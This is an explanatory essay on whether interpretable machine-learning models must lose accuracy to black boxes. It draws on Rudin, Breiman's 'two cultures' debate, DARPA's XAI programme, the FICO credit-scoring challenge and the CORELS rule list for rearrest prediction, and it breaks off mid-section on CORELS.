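# The trade-off between interpretability and performance in AI systems, and whether it reflects a split between academic and corporate priorities

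## What the trade-off claim says

Machine-learning models use records of past cases to make predictions about new ones, and some are much easier for a person to follow than others. For example, a bank could predict whether loan applicants will repay by using a list of ten rules, each of the form "if the applicant missed two payments last year, predict default; otherwise go to the next rule". A loan officer can apply the list by hand and point to the rule that produced the prediction. The bank could instead use a large neural network, which turns the applicant's data into a prediction through millions of multiplications and additions. The officer could inspect every number in the network and still not know why it predicted that an applicant would default. Much of the machine-learning literature assumes that the rule list would make more wrong predictions than the network. This supposed loss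 of accuracy is the trade-off between interpretability and performance.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. It has no agreed unit, and Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it cannot have an all-purpose definition, because what counts as understandable depends on the field. For rule lists and decision trees (flowcharts of yes/no questions), researchers usually count the rules or questions, and that measure is adequate for the loan models. Performance is how well a model does its task. For the bank, this means accuracy, the share of correct predictions on applicants whose records were not used in training.

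A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin says this can happen because the model is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Even a list of ten rules is therefore a black box if its vendor keeps it secret. Publishing the list might cost the vendor money but would not change the model's predictions, so the supposed trade-off between interpretability and performance concerns only complicated models.

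An inherently interpretable model, such as the rule list, is designed so that people can read its computation. A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation of a black box after training, often in the form of a second, simpler model that imitates the first. *Improving Explanations* (2026) points out that such explanations don't affect accuracy, since the black box still makes the predictions, but may not be faithful to what it computes. Rudin goes further and says they cannot be entirely faithful, because an explanation that matched the black box's computation exactly would make the black box unnecessary. Since post-hoc explanations don't affect accuracy, the dispute about lost performance is mostly about inherently interpretable models.

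### Three claims under one name

*Improving Explanations* calls the existence of the trade-off contentious. Some of the disagreement probably comes from people defending and attacking different claims. The necessity claim is that interpretable models must perform worse. The frequency claim is weaker and says that they usually do. The effort claim is that interpretable models can often perform as well, but making one takes work that people seldom put in.

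The necessity claim is the easiest to refute, because one task on which an interpretable model does as well as the best black box is enough to disprove it. It also lacks a general proof. In *Shaking up the dogma*, a philosophical analysis of the trade-off, Grote and Buchholz say they know of none, and they contrast this with the conflict between certain measures of fairness, for which an impossibility theorem exists. They suggest that a proof is difficult partly because accuracy is defined narrowly and interpretability vaguely.

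Theorems about the trade-off become possible once someone defines what counts as interpretable. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) studies sorting data points into k groups, and calls a grouping explainable if a tree of threshold questions about single features ("is income above 30,000?") can produce it. The paper measures error with k-medians, a standard way of scoring groupings. It proves that on some data sets every explainable grouping has at least about ln k times the error of the best grouping. It also proves that some explainable grouping always stays within a ceiling, which for five groups is about 3.1 times the lowest possible error. Some loss in performance is therefore unavoidable on the worst data sets, but the theorem doesn't establish what happens on typical ones.

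*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether a decision tree built from simple questions can reproduce a given pattern depends on both the pattern and the questions. For example, a tree might have to tell whether a point lies inside a circle. If it may ask only about the point's horizontal position, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the right answer on all data, however large it grows. If it may ask which side of any straight line the point is on, some tree always comes as close as desired, but Bressan and colleagues expect the required depth to grow without limit as the data get closer to the circle's edge. If an empty margin separates the inside points from the outside ones, a tree of one fixed depth works for every data set. These results therefore don't support a general claim that interpretability must reduce performance,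 or that a small accurate tree always exists.

A single success or failure is weak evidence for or against the frequency claim. Testing it requires counting how often the gap appears across many tasks, and the claim fails if the gap is absent or negligible in most of them. The result will depend heavily on which tasks are counted. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026), for instance, singles out the data sets on which a black box is more than 2% more accurate than a single decision tree, which implies that the gap varies. The comparison must also be fair to interpretable models. Rudin objects to comparing CART, a tree-building algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and concluding that interpretable models are less accurate. CART chooses the questions in its trees by rules of thumb, and Rudin (2025) adds in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*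 that its failure to find a good tree does not show that no good tree exists.

As for the effort claim, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes it as a trade-off between interpretability and efficiency, where efficiency means needing less specialist work to set up a model. Experts have to decide what would make a model understandable in their field and construct meaningful features, and then a computer has to solve a harder search problem. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, who are firmly on the side of interpretable models, concede that these are easier to check and use but "not easier to design". Two kinds of evidence would count against the effort claim: off-the-shelf interpretable methods that match black boxes with no extra work, or careful teams that did the work and still fell short. (The word "seldom" needs its own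 evidence, about what teams actually do.)

The effort claim can also make the frequency claim seem better supported than it is. Rudin thinks belief in the trade-off has kept many researchers from trying to build an interpretable model. If so, a survey of models in use would find few good interpretable ones, whether or not they could be built.

Sometimes an interpretable model can be as accurate as a less readable one but takes much more computation to find. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) gives an example that can be applied to loans: approve if every condition in list A holds, or every condition in list B, or every condition in list C. A person can read such a rule, but under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm can in general find one from data in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. The same rule can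 also be written as a long chain of three-way "or" statements joined by "and". With ten yes/no features there are 8,000 candidate triples to choose from, and a computer can learn the chain quickly, although it needs more data. The best possible accuracy is the same in both forms. This is a worst case, and in practice the searches have become much faster. Rudin reports that current algorithms find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even on large data sets.

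### What restricting the choice of model does to the error

Dziugaite and her co-authors' main argument is about accuracy and does not depend on a definition of interpretability. They assume that someone has already sorted all the models under consideration into interpretable and not interpretable, without looking at the training data. Then they ask how the error changes if the learning algorithm can choose only from the interpretable ones.

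Write H for the full class of models and H_I for the interpretable ones within it. The risk of a model is the probability that it misclassifies a new case, and R\*(H) is the lowest risk that any model in H achieves. Every model in H_I also belongs to H, so

R\*(H_I) − R\*(H) ≥ 0.

This difference is the "price of interpretability". It can be zero but not negative, because a rule list is itself a model, so the best rule list cannot outperform the best model overall.

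No bank gets to use the best model in a class, though. It gets the one that best fits the records it happens to have, including their accidents, and that model will usually do somewhat worse on new applicants. The shortfall is the estimation error:

risk of the trained model = lowest risk in its class + estimation error.

A larger class offers more ways to fit chance patterns in the data, so its estimation error is often larger. Statistical learning theory gives an upper bound on this error of order √(d/m), where m is the number of records and d (the VC dimension) is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Restricting the class can lower d but never raise it. Dziugaite and colleagues caution that a particular trained model may do much better than this worst case, so one cannot infer from a network's size alone that it will overfit badly.

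In an invented example of how the two terms interact, the lowest possible error is 10% for models of any kind and 12% for rule lists. With 500 records, estimation adds 4 points to the first figure and 1 point to the second. In the example, both estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of records, as the ceiling does.

| Records | Error of the trained model, any kind | Error of the trained rule list |
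|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 + 4 = 14% | 12 + 1 = 13% |
| 2,000 | 10 + 2 = 12% | 12 + 0.5 = 12.5% |
| Very many | about 10% | about 12% |

The performance lost to interpretability is 2 points in every row, yet a bank with 500 records would find that the rule list wins by a point. The two models tie at about 1,125 records, and with many more the rule list loses by about 2 points. So an experiment that compares trained models measures the effect of the amount of data as well as the loss from interpretability. If an interpretable model wins on a small data set, that's a good reason to use it there, but weak evidence that it would still win with a hundred times the data.

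The small class can also lose its advantage with fewer records than in the table. When the best model in the full class makes almost no errors, the estimation error for that class can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. If the best interpretable model still makes a fair number of errors, the black box may then become more accurate with relatively few records.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) state the trade-off without mentioning accuracy. They say an interpretable model is less expressive, meaning it can fit a smaller range of functions. This is easier to defend than a claim about accuracy, since a ten-rule list plainly can represent fewer patterns than a large network. But lower expressivity reduces accuracy only when the pattern in the data lies outside that smaller range.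 They usually advise choosing the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the problem.

### The frontier and the Rashomon set

Interpretability is a matter of degree, since a five-rule list is easier to follow than a ten-rule one. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) look for the model with the lowest error at each level of complexity: the best list with one rule, the best with two, and so on. These models form the frontier, where improving either interpretability or performance means losing some of the other. The price of a ten-rule limit is the error at ten rules minus the error with no limit.

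The trade-off exists only along the frontier. A badly built model falls short of it, and its designers could make it simpler, more accurate or both without sacrificing either. A comparison that uses CART to represent interpretable models may therefore be measuring CART's distance from the frontier rather than the trade-off.

A frontier is also only as reliable as its measure of interpretability. Bertsimas and colleagues show two decision trees that distinguish two species of iris, each with three questions and two mistakes. In one, the first question already separates most of the flowers; in the other, the first question leaves a high error that the later ones reduce. Counting questions rates the trees as equally interpretable, though Bertsimas and colleagues think one is easier to understand.

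Tracing a whole frontier can take a great deal of computation, so it would help to know beforehand whether a simple and accurate model is likely to exist. Much of the case against the trade-off rests on an argument that such a model is often likely to exist. The argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that perform nearly as well as the best one on a given problem. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the set by a tolerance θ. A model belongs if its error on the training data is at most θ above the lowest training error in its class of models. If the best model errs on 10% of the records and θ is 1 percentage point, every model in the class with an error of 11% or less belongs.

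If all possible models are points in a space, with similar models close together and simple ones scattered among them, the Rashomon set is a region of that space. The larger the region, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Semenova and colleagues calculated how many simple models are needed in an artificial case where the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 models. If 1% of all the models are good, 526 simple ones are enough for a 99% chance that the best of them comes close to the best model overall. If only 0.1% are good, 5,156 are needed.

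Simple models are not actually drawn at random, so the authors also prove a version of the result that doesn't assume they are. It requires every model in the Rashomon set to have a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model to change its error only slightly. The first condition is needed because even a large Rashomon set can contain no simple models if they are all clustered elsewhere in the model space. The second is needed because a simple model close to a good one may otherwise still have a high error. The authors say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. Rudin and her 2024 co-authors consider the closeness condition reasonable at least for decision trees, since shallow trees can approximate deeper ones.

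The size of the Rashomon set depends partly on the problem. Rudin's explanation starts from noise, meaning outcomes that the available data do not settle. Two loan applicants with identical records may fare differently because one later falls ill, which no model can predict from the records. Noise makes overfitting easier, so modellers turn to simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of the models look about equally good. Recognising a chair in a photograph is different because the same picture always gets the same answer. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon set may not be as large for such problems, and neural networks dominate in images and language. Her argument therefore gives good reason to expect that interpretability would reduce performance only slightly in lending, but much weaker reason to expect the same in a language model.

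*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends an easy check for a large Rashomon set, which is to run several very different algorithms on the same data, because similar results tend to go with a large set. If a bank's neural network, boosted trees and logistic regression all have similar error rates, the bank has good reason to search thoroughly for a rule list. If the network is well ahead of the other models, the search is less certain to succeed.

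## Where the claim came from: Breiman in 2001 and DARPA in 2016

In 2001 Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had helped invent CART, published *Statistical Modeling*, an essay in which he stated the trade-off in general terms and described a split between two groups of people who analyse data. Breiman (2001) pictures nature as a box. Inputs such as a patient's test results go in, an outcome such as survival comes out, and the analyst sees only the inputs and outcomes.

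People in what he calls the data modelling culture make an assumption about the inside of the box, for example that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They then estimate the weights, draw conclusions about nature from them, and test whether the data are compatible with the assumption. People in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside of the box as unknown. They look for any function that predicts the outcomes well, and they check it on cases that they kept out of the training data. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture and 2% in the algorithmic one, which also had many members outside statistics. He gives no source for these figures. Brad Efron of Stanford, who wrote one of the four comments printed with the essay, thought the prediction culture around Stanford was a lot bigger than 2%.

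The two cultures differ in how they judge a model, which is separate from whether people can interpret it. Breiman's examples of algorithmic models include neural networks but also decision trees, which he thought were very easy to interpret.

### Thirteen years as a consultant

Breiman formed his views outside universities. After seven years as an academic probabilist, he resigned and worked as a freelance consultant for thirteen years. One project was to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead for the US Environmental Protection Agency. The analysts fitted large linear regressions with more than 450 weather variables, but the project failed because the final formula raised too many false alarms.

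In another project, the agency wanted to determine from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. A mass spectrum records the weights of the fragments a compound breaks into. Standard methods worked poorly on spectra of different lengths. The solution was to research what chlorine looks like in a spectrum, turn that knowledge into 1,500 yes/no questions, and have an algorithm build a decision tree from them. The tree was 95% accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. So one of Breiman's formative successes used an interpretable kind of model and required the sort of specialist work that the effort claim describes.

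Breiman concluded that consultants get paid for finding good solutions, and that accuracy on held-back cases shows how good a solution is. When he told a friend in the Berkeley statistics department about decision trees, the friend first asked what model he assumed for the data. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, finds Breiman's emphasis on prediction unsurprising given this history.

The history partly supports the idea that the trade-off reflects employers' priorities. But the clients Breiman names are mostly government agencies and courts, not companies. He describes the people who developed algorithmic models from the mid-1980s as mostly young computer scientists, physicists and engineers, and he doesn't say how many worked in industry.

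### Grades for trees and forests

Breiman wrote that accuracy "generally requires more complex prediction methods". The word "generally" makes this a frequency claim. In his next sentence, he drops the qualification and says that simple, interpretable functions are not the most accurate predictors, which is close to the necessity claim.

Most of Breiman's evidence concerns decision trees, which he gave an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He based the A+ on his own judgement rather than a count of the questions in a tree, but he had seen people understand one. In the late 1970s he showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree that predicted how long criminal cases would take. One of its questions separated out District N, where cases were slower. As Breiman was leaving, he heard a judge say he had known the people in District N were dragging their feet.

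A random forest is a collection of perhaps 100 trees. The computer grows each tree with some randomness, for example by considering only a few randomly chosen variables for each question. Every tree votes on a new case, and the forest predicts the outcome with the most votes. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because working out how 100 different trees arrived at a majority is hopeless in practice.

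He compared forests with single CART trees on ten data sets, and the forests made fewer errors on all ten. These six show the range:

| Data set | Error of single tree | Error of forest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 1.1 |
| DNA | 6.2% | 3.9% | 2.3 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 3.0 |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 8.4 |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 9.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 10.9 |

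This is good evidence that forests were more accurate than the trees people could build in 2001. It's weaker evidence about how much accuracy interpretability sacrifices, because other trees may be more accurate than CART's and just as interpretable, and the figures leave out every other kind of interpretable model. The differences vary a lot, and a hospital might well accept one extra error per hundred diabetes cases in exchange for a model its doctors can read. The small difference for diabetes and the large ones for letters and digits fit Rudin's argument that interpretable models lose little accuracy when outcomes are noisy. The glass data fit it less well, since both error rates are high and the difference is still large.

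### What Breiman learned from a black box

Breiman recommended aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. He thought framing the matter as a choice between accuracy and interpretability was a mistake, because a model's purpose is to provide reliable information about how inputs relate to outcomes. A readable model that predicts badly may provide wrong information.

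Breiman's main example is a data set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a weighted sum that doctors were used to reading, had an error rate of 17.4%. Its weights suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting survival for everyone.

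A random forest had an error rate of 12.3%. To find out which variables it relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among the patients a tree had not trained on and measured how much the errors increased. They increased most for variables 12 and 17. A forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better because the two were highly correlated, so either could replace the other.

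Breiman then put variable 12 by itself into a logistic regression. The error rate was 15.7%, lower than that of the regression with all 19 variables and only 3.4 points higher than the forest's, a difference of about five patients out of 155. The true difference is probably a little larger, because he picked the variable after analysing the same patients. In this case, studying a black box helped him find a better interpretable model, a formula with a single variable that anyone could read.

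Breiman had therefore given up on reading the model itself, but he still wanted to use it to understand the disease. Rudin draws a similar distinction between understanding how a model works and understanding how the world works. Shuffling a variable shows how much the forest's accuracy across all patients depends on it, but not why the forest predicted that a particular patient would die. It would be of little use to someone who wanted to challenge a single decision.

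Efron doubted even the general lesson. In an earlier analysis, he and a colleague had repeatedly resampled the patients and recorded which variables came out as important. Variable 12 or 17 was important in 60% of the samples, but variable 19 was important in 59%. Efron asked in what sense any of them was important. Breiman conceded that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition yet.

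### Replies from academic statisticians

David Cox of Oxford objected that many predictions concern conditions unlike those in the data. Suppose a health ministry asks how many cancers it would prevent by cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. An analyst can't answer by holding back some past cases and counting a model's errors on them, because none of those cases come from a country that made the cut. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He somewhat reluctantly accepted black boxes for short-term economic forecasts and flood warnings. Breiman agreed with him about the difficult cases, but complained that Cox had picked some of the least interesting uses of algorithmic models. Cox's objection also applies to the error rates in the table, which measure performance only on new cases that resemble the old ones.

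Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning the new method than "the dull old standard." Rudin later made a similar complaint about unfair comparisons with CART. Efron also thought prediction alone is only occasionally enough. A post office only needs a program that reads addresses correctly, but the hepatitis researcher also wanted to understand the disease. Breiman replied that science moves from simple models to complex ones, and that physicists accept general relativity even though Newton's equations are easier. The analogy is imperfect because physicists can write down the equations of relativity and reason from them, which nobody can do with the votes of 100 trees.

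Emanuel Parzen of Texas A&M came closest to explaining the split by organisations' different goals. He preferred to call Breiman's two goals "management", meaning the pursuit of profit and practical answers in the short run, and "science", meaning the pursuit of lasting knowledge about nature. He added that the t-test, now widely used by scientists, began as a management tool for improving Guinness.

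### Readable scorecards at Fair Isaac

In the comment from industry, Bruce Hoadley defended models that people could read, which suggests that companies didn't simply prefer prediction to understanding. He worked in research at Fair Isaac, which had made money from credit scoring since the 1960s. He agreed with Breiman that performance on test data should decide between models. But he reported that clients insisted on interpretable ones, and that the company sometimes couldn't put a model into use until lawyers and regulators had approved it.

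Fair Isaac's standard product was a segmented scorecard. In Hoadley's simplified example, the raw data are 24 numbers, a credit card customer's monthly bills and payments over the last 12 months. Analysts turn them into meaningful characteristics, such as how often in the last six months the customer was more than two months behind. They divide each characteristic into about ten ranges and assign points to each range. A shallow decision tree sorts customers into about ten groups, each with its own scorecard. A clerk could score a customer by finding the right group and adding up the points. The company also constrained the scorecards so that, for instance, a worse record of late payment could never raise the score.

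Hoadley built a larger scorecard called the Fat Scorecard. It had 162 weights and used 27 characteristics, compared with about 15 in a typical scorecard. On the test data, it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. It also beat a thinner scorecard on the original test data and on samples from one, two and three years later. There was thus a trade-off between the thin and fat scorecards, but none between the fat scorecard and the neural network. Hoadley cautioned that this result might not hold on every data set.

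The Fat Scorecard also shows that a person may follow a calculation without learning much from its parts. Only one of the 162 weights was statistically significant. A lender could see exactly how many points a late payment took off a score, but would have had little reason to treat that number as a fact about borrowers.

Hoadley made a more general claim, which he jokingly called the Ping-Pong theorem. He said that if Fair Isaac gave Breiman its data and revealed how well its best model performed, Breiman could build a random forest that did better, and that if Breiman then revealed his result, Fair Isaac could build a segmented scorecard that beat the forest. Hoadley thought the company's experience of such contests favored it, but he gave no error rates, and the company sold the product he was praising. He admitted that the winning scorecard might need more characteristics and more groups.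 Each round could therefore make the scorecard harder to read. Hoadley also raised the danger that both sides could fit chance patterns in the test data if they kept reusing it.

Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception. He described a computer scientist at a money management firm who used large neural networks to predict stock prices. To satisfy clients, the scientist fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed them those. In both stock prediction and credit rating, Breiman wrote, accuracy comes first and interpretability "can be finessed". So the professor was recommending black boxes with post-hoc explanations, while the man from the credit-scoring company was defending inherently interpretable models. The exchange shows that a company can have commercial and legal reasons to want a readable model, though one exchange can't settle what companies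 and universities generally prefer.

### DARPA's chart

Fifteen years later, the trade-off appeared in a research programme of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA's call for proposals of 10 August 2016, asserts an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It then makes the weaker claim that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. It cites neither data nor Breiman for this.

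The call comes closest to an argument in a short history. Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and they could list their steps, but they were expensive to build and coped badly with the real world. Machine-learning systems worked better and were harder to explain. But the two generations differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that readability held the early systems back.

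A chart plotting prediction accuracy against explainability, for techniques ranging from deep learning to decision trees, made the claim easier to picture. Rudin attributes the chart to the call, but none of the captions of the call's six figures describes it. It appears in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides that the programme's manager, David Gunning, presented to prospective applicants the next day. The chart wasn't based on data, and DARPA didn't claim that it was. The axes have no scale, and the slide gives no source for the positions and labels explainability "notional", meaning that the values are only illustrative. Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019 and again called it notional, as did Gunning's successor, Turek, in the 2021 slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

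Gunning used the chart to call for new techniques that are more explainable and still perform well. The slide describes the existing techniques as those of "today", and a version in Gunning (2017), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, has the labels "Today" and "Tomorrow". If new techniques could improve explainability without losing performance, the chart described the tools of 2016 rather than an inherent limit.

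Rudin calls the chart a fictional depiction and thinks it shows blind belief in a myth. She objects to the missing data and scales, and also that the chart seems to assume someone runs several algorithms once on a fixed data set. In real projects, analysts look at the results, find mistakes in the data, correct them and try again. An interpretable model makes those mistakes easier to find.

She gives the example of a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models had few, meaningful features. This is one project, described by someone who worked on it, and she doesn't say how large the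 improvement was. A black box trained on the corrected data might also have done well. Still, the example shows that interpretability can raise accuracy during development, which a comparison of finished models on fixed data would miss.

### What the programme found

DARPA had planned to collect the measurements that the chart lacked. Under the 2016 call, a government evaluator would set common test problems, measure each system's accuracy and how much its explanations helped users, and take the same measurements for existing techniques as a baseline. Eleven teams began building systems in 2017, seven led by universities and four by companies or research institutes.

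The common problems never became the basis of the evaluation. In *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by the programme's managers and evaluator, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) explain that exploring many approaches in many fields soon seemed more valuable. The teams ran user studies with about 12,700 participants in total, but on different tasks, so their results can't replace the chart's notional positions with measured ones.

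Gunning and colleagues now describe the inherent tension as an assumption of the programme, though one they consider consistent with research at the time. They report evidence from the programme that explainability can improve performance. They suggest that training a system to give explanations as well as answers provides it with extra information about the task, which may help it learn a better internal representation. They caution that this may not hold in all cases, and they give no accuracy figures to support it. The finding also concerns systems that produce explanations, and a neural network can learn to do that while its own computation remains as hard to read as before. It is evidence against the idea that explanations must reduce accuracy, but it does little to show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using an inherently interpretable model.

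## Credit scoring and rearrest prediction

In 2018 Fair Isaac (now FICO), whose scorecards Hoadley had defended against Breiman, ran a public contest called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. The company gave entrants the credit histories of 10,459 people and asked them to predict who would fail to repay a loan. Each history had 23 factors, such as the number of months since the person opened their oldest account, the percentage of their accounts with no late payments, and the number of recent credit inquiries. About half of the people had defaulted, so a model that made the same prediction for everyone would be right about half the time.

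Accounts of the task differ. Cynthia Rudin, who entered with a team mostly from Duke University, has described it as building a black box and then explaining it. The team's 2018 paper by Chen, Lin and colleagues, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, says FICO wanted explanations of the whole model and of single predictions, but not necessarily a model that people could read from beginning to end. NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*, about the team that came second, doesn't mention a black box and says FICO wanted a model that was both accurate and easy to understand. Most entrants built a black box and explained it, according to the Duke team, but the Duke team itself and the winning team from IBM did not.

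### Ten subscales and one score

The Duke entry is a "two-layer additive risk model". Its designers wanted a model that splits into parts that each make sense on their own, and they did not measure interpretability by counting rules.

The model first turns every factor into yes/no questions. One factor is an external risk estimate, which combines several other signs of risk and is higher for safer applicants. The questions are whether it is below 64, 71, 76 and 81, and each "yes" adds points for risk. An applicant with an estimate of 60 is below all four thresholds and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 points. The model subtracts 1.094 for everyone whose estimate is on file, which leaves this applicant with 1.799. Because none of the four questions can have negative points, a lower estimate can never reduce the predicted risk. FICO had asked for this property in several factors, and Fair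 Isaac's old scorecards had it too.

Related factors then go into one of ten subscales, with between one and four factors in each. For example, three factors about how long the applicant has had credit form a subscale called Trade Open Time ("trade" is the industry's word for a credit account). Each subscale adds up the points of its factors and a constant, b_k. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the total into a probability of default:

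r_k = σ(b_k + points from the factors in subscale k)

The external risk estimate is the only factor in its subscale, which produces its own prediction. Every applicant whose estimate is below 64 gets 1.799 points and a predicted probability of 81.9%, which implies a constant of about −0.29.

Finally, the model multiplies each of the ten probabilities by a weight, α_k, adds them to another constant, and applies the logistic function again:

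r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Chen and colleagues give the example of an applicant, Demo 1, whose predicted risk of default is 95.2%. The delinquency subscale contributes the most, 1.973 points, because the applicant had a bad record of late payment in the past year and had paid late on at least 5% of accounts. Trade Open Time contributes 1.947, mainly because the accounts had been on file for an average of 48 months or less. These two subscales add up to 3.92, but a probability of 95.2% corresponds to a total of about 2.99, so the other eight subscales and the constant must add up to about −0.93. Since the subscales can only add to the risk, the constant must be negative.

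A loan officer could check all of this with a calculator, and the team built an interactive display that shows the arithmetic for each subscale. The short summaries are less satisfactory. Demo 1's four most important factors include average account age twice, as "48 months or less" and "69 months or less".

### Who won, and on what measure

In slides from 2021, Rudin compares the results:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
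|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Best black box on each measure | 73% (boosted trees) | 0.80 (neural network) |
| IBM's winning entry | 71.8% | 0.62 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. The Duke model's lead over the black boxes is best treated as a tie. The team repeated the test on ten different tenths of the data, each held out from training in turn. The model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points across these tests, and its lead over the strongest black boxes was not statistically significant.

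IBM's entry was much shorter than Duke's. Lawless, Dash and colleagues, in *Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, print it in full. It predicts that an applicant will repay if either of these rules holds:

- The applicant has at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and a revolving balance of at most 63% of the credit limit.
- The applicant has at most 22 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 76, and a revolving balance of at most 78% of the credit limit.

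The figures for IBM come from a competitor, and the AUC looks wrong. A yes/no rule can't rank two applicants who get the same answer, and AUC calculations usually count such a tie as half a success. If half of the applicants defaulted, the rule's AUC would therefore equal its accuracy, about 0.72, rather than the reported 0.62. Even 0.72 is well below the 0.806 for Duke's model, so a lender who wants to rank applicants by risk would have good reason to prefer Duke's. IBM Research (2019) later combined such rules with regression, which produces probabilities.

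The accuracy figure holds up better. In their own tests, Lawless and colleagues found that rule sets from IBM's method were right 71.7% of the time on average, only 1.4 points below a random forest's 73.1%. The Duke team's random forest had reached 69.7% at best, so Duke had probably tuned it badly, though even Lawless's forest did not beat Duke's model. Efron's warning about the effort people put into their own methods applies to interpretable models too.

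The prizes are not evidence about accuracy. FICO says the winning team scored highest on how useful its explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not see the model's prediction, and on how quickly such a person could go through them. The Duke team, which lost on this measure, reports that the judges saw partial explanations for only four applicants, had to work out what the model would predict, and could not use the entrants' interactive displays. This procedure would favour two short rules over ten subscales. In a separate evaluation, FICO ranked Duke first and gave it a "Recognition Prize". The company also says on its website that a credit-scoring model can predict very well without being a black box.

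### A rule list for rearrest

Rudin's other main example concerns people leaving jail or prison in the United States. COMPAS is a commercial score that courts and parole boards use to judge how likely someone is to be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an alternative called CORELS, developed at Berkeley, Harvard and Duke. From records in Broward County, Florida, CORELS learned this list for predicting rearrest within two years:

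1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

On cases held back for testing, the CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Rudin says the two make similar proportions of each kind of mistake. Both are wrong about a third of the time, which is a lot for a tool used in deciding whether someone stays in prison.

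The result is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about the trade-off. COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the owner published it, so it may be a black box only because it is secret. Comparing CORELS with a complicated model trained on the same records is a fairer test. Angelino and colleagues report that their lists were as accurate as random forests, which supports Rudin more directly. The comparison with COMPAS is also incomplete, because COMPAS gives graded scores and the list gives only a yes or no. Accuracy at one cut-off does not measure how well the scores rank people within each group.

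The secrecy also made it hard to settle whether COMPAS was biased, because outsiders could not inspect its formula. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that this post-hoc explanation may not match how COMPAS calculates its scores. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, and COMPAS does not seem to be a simple weighted sum, so ProPublica's formula could depend on race even if COMPAS does not. Rudin reports that in her team's tests, models predicted COMPAS scores about equally well with and without race. Anyone can see that the rule list does not include race as a condition, though race may still affect its predictions through the number of prior offences.

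### How CORELS proves that its list is the best

When CART produces a poor tree, its search may be to blame. CORELS removes this doubt for rule lists. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the training error by at least 1 percentage point.

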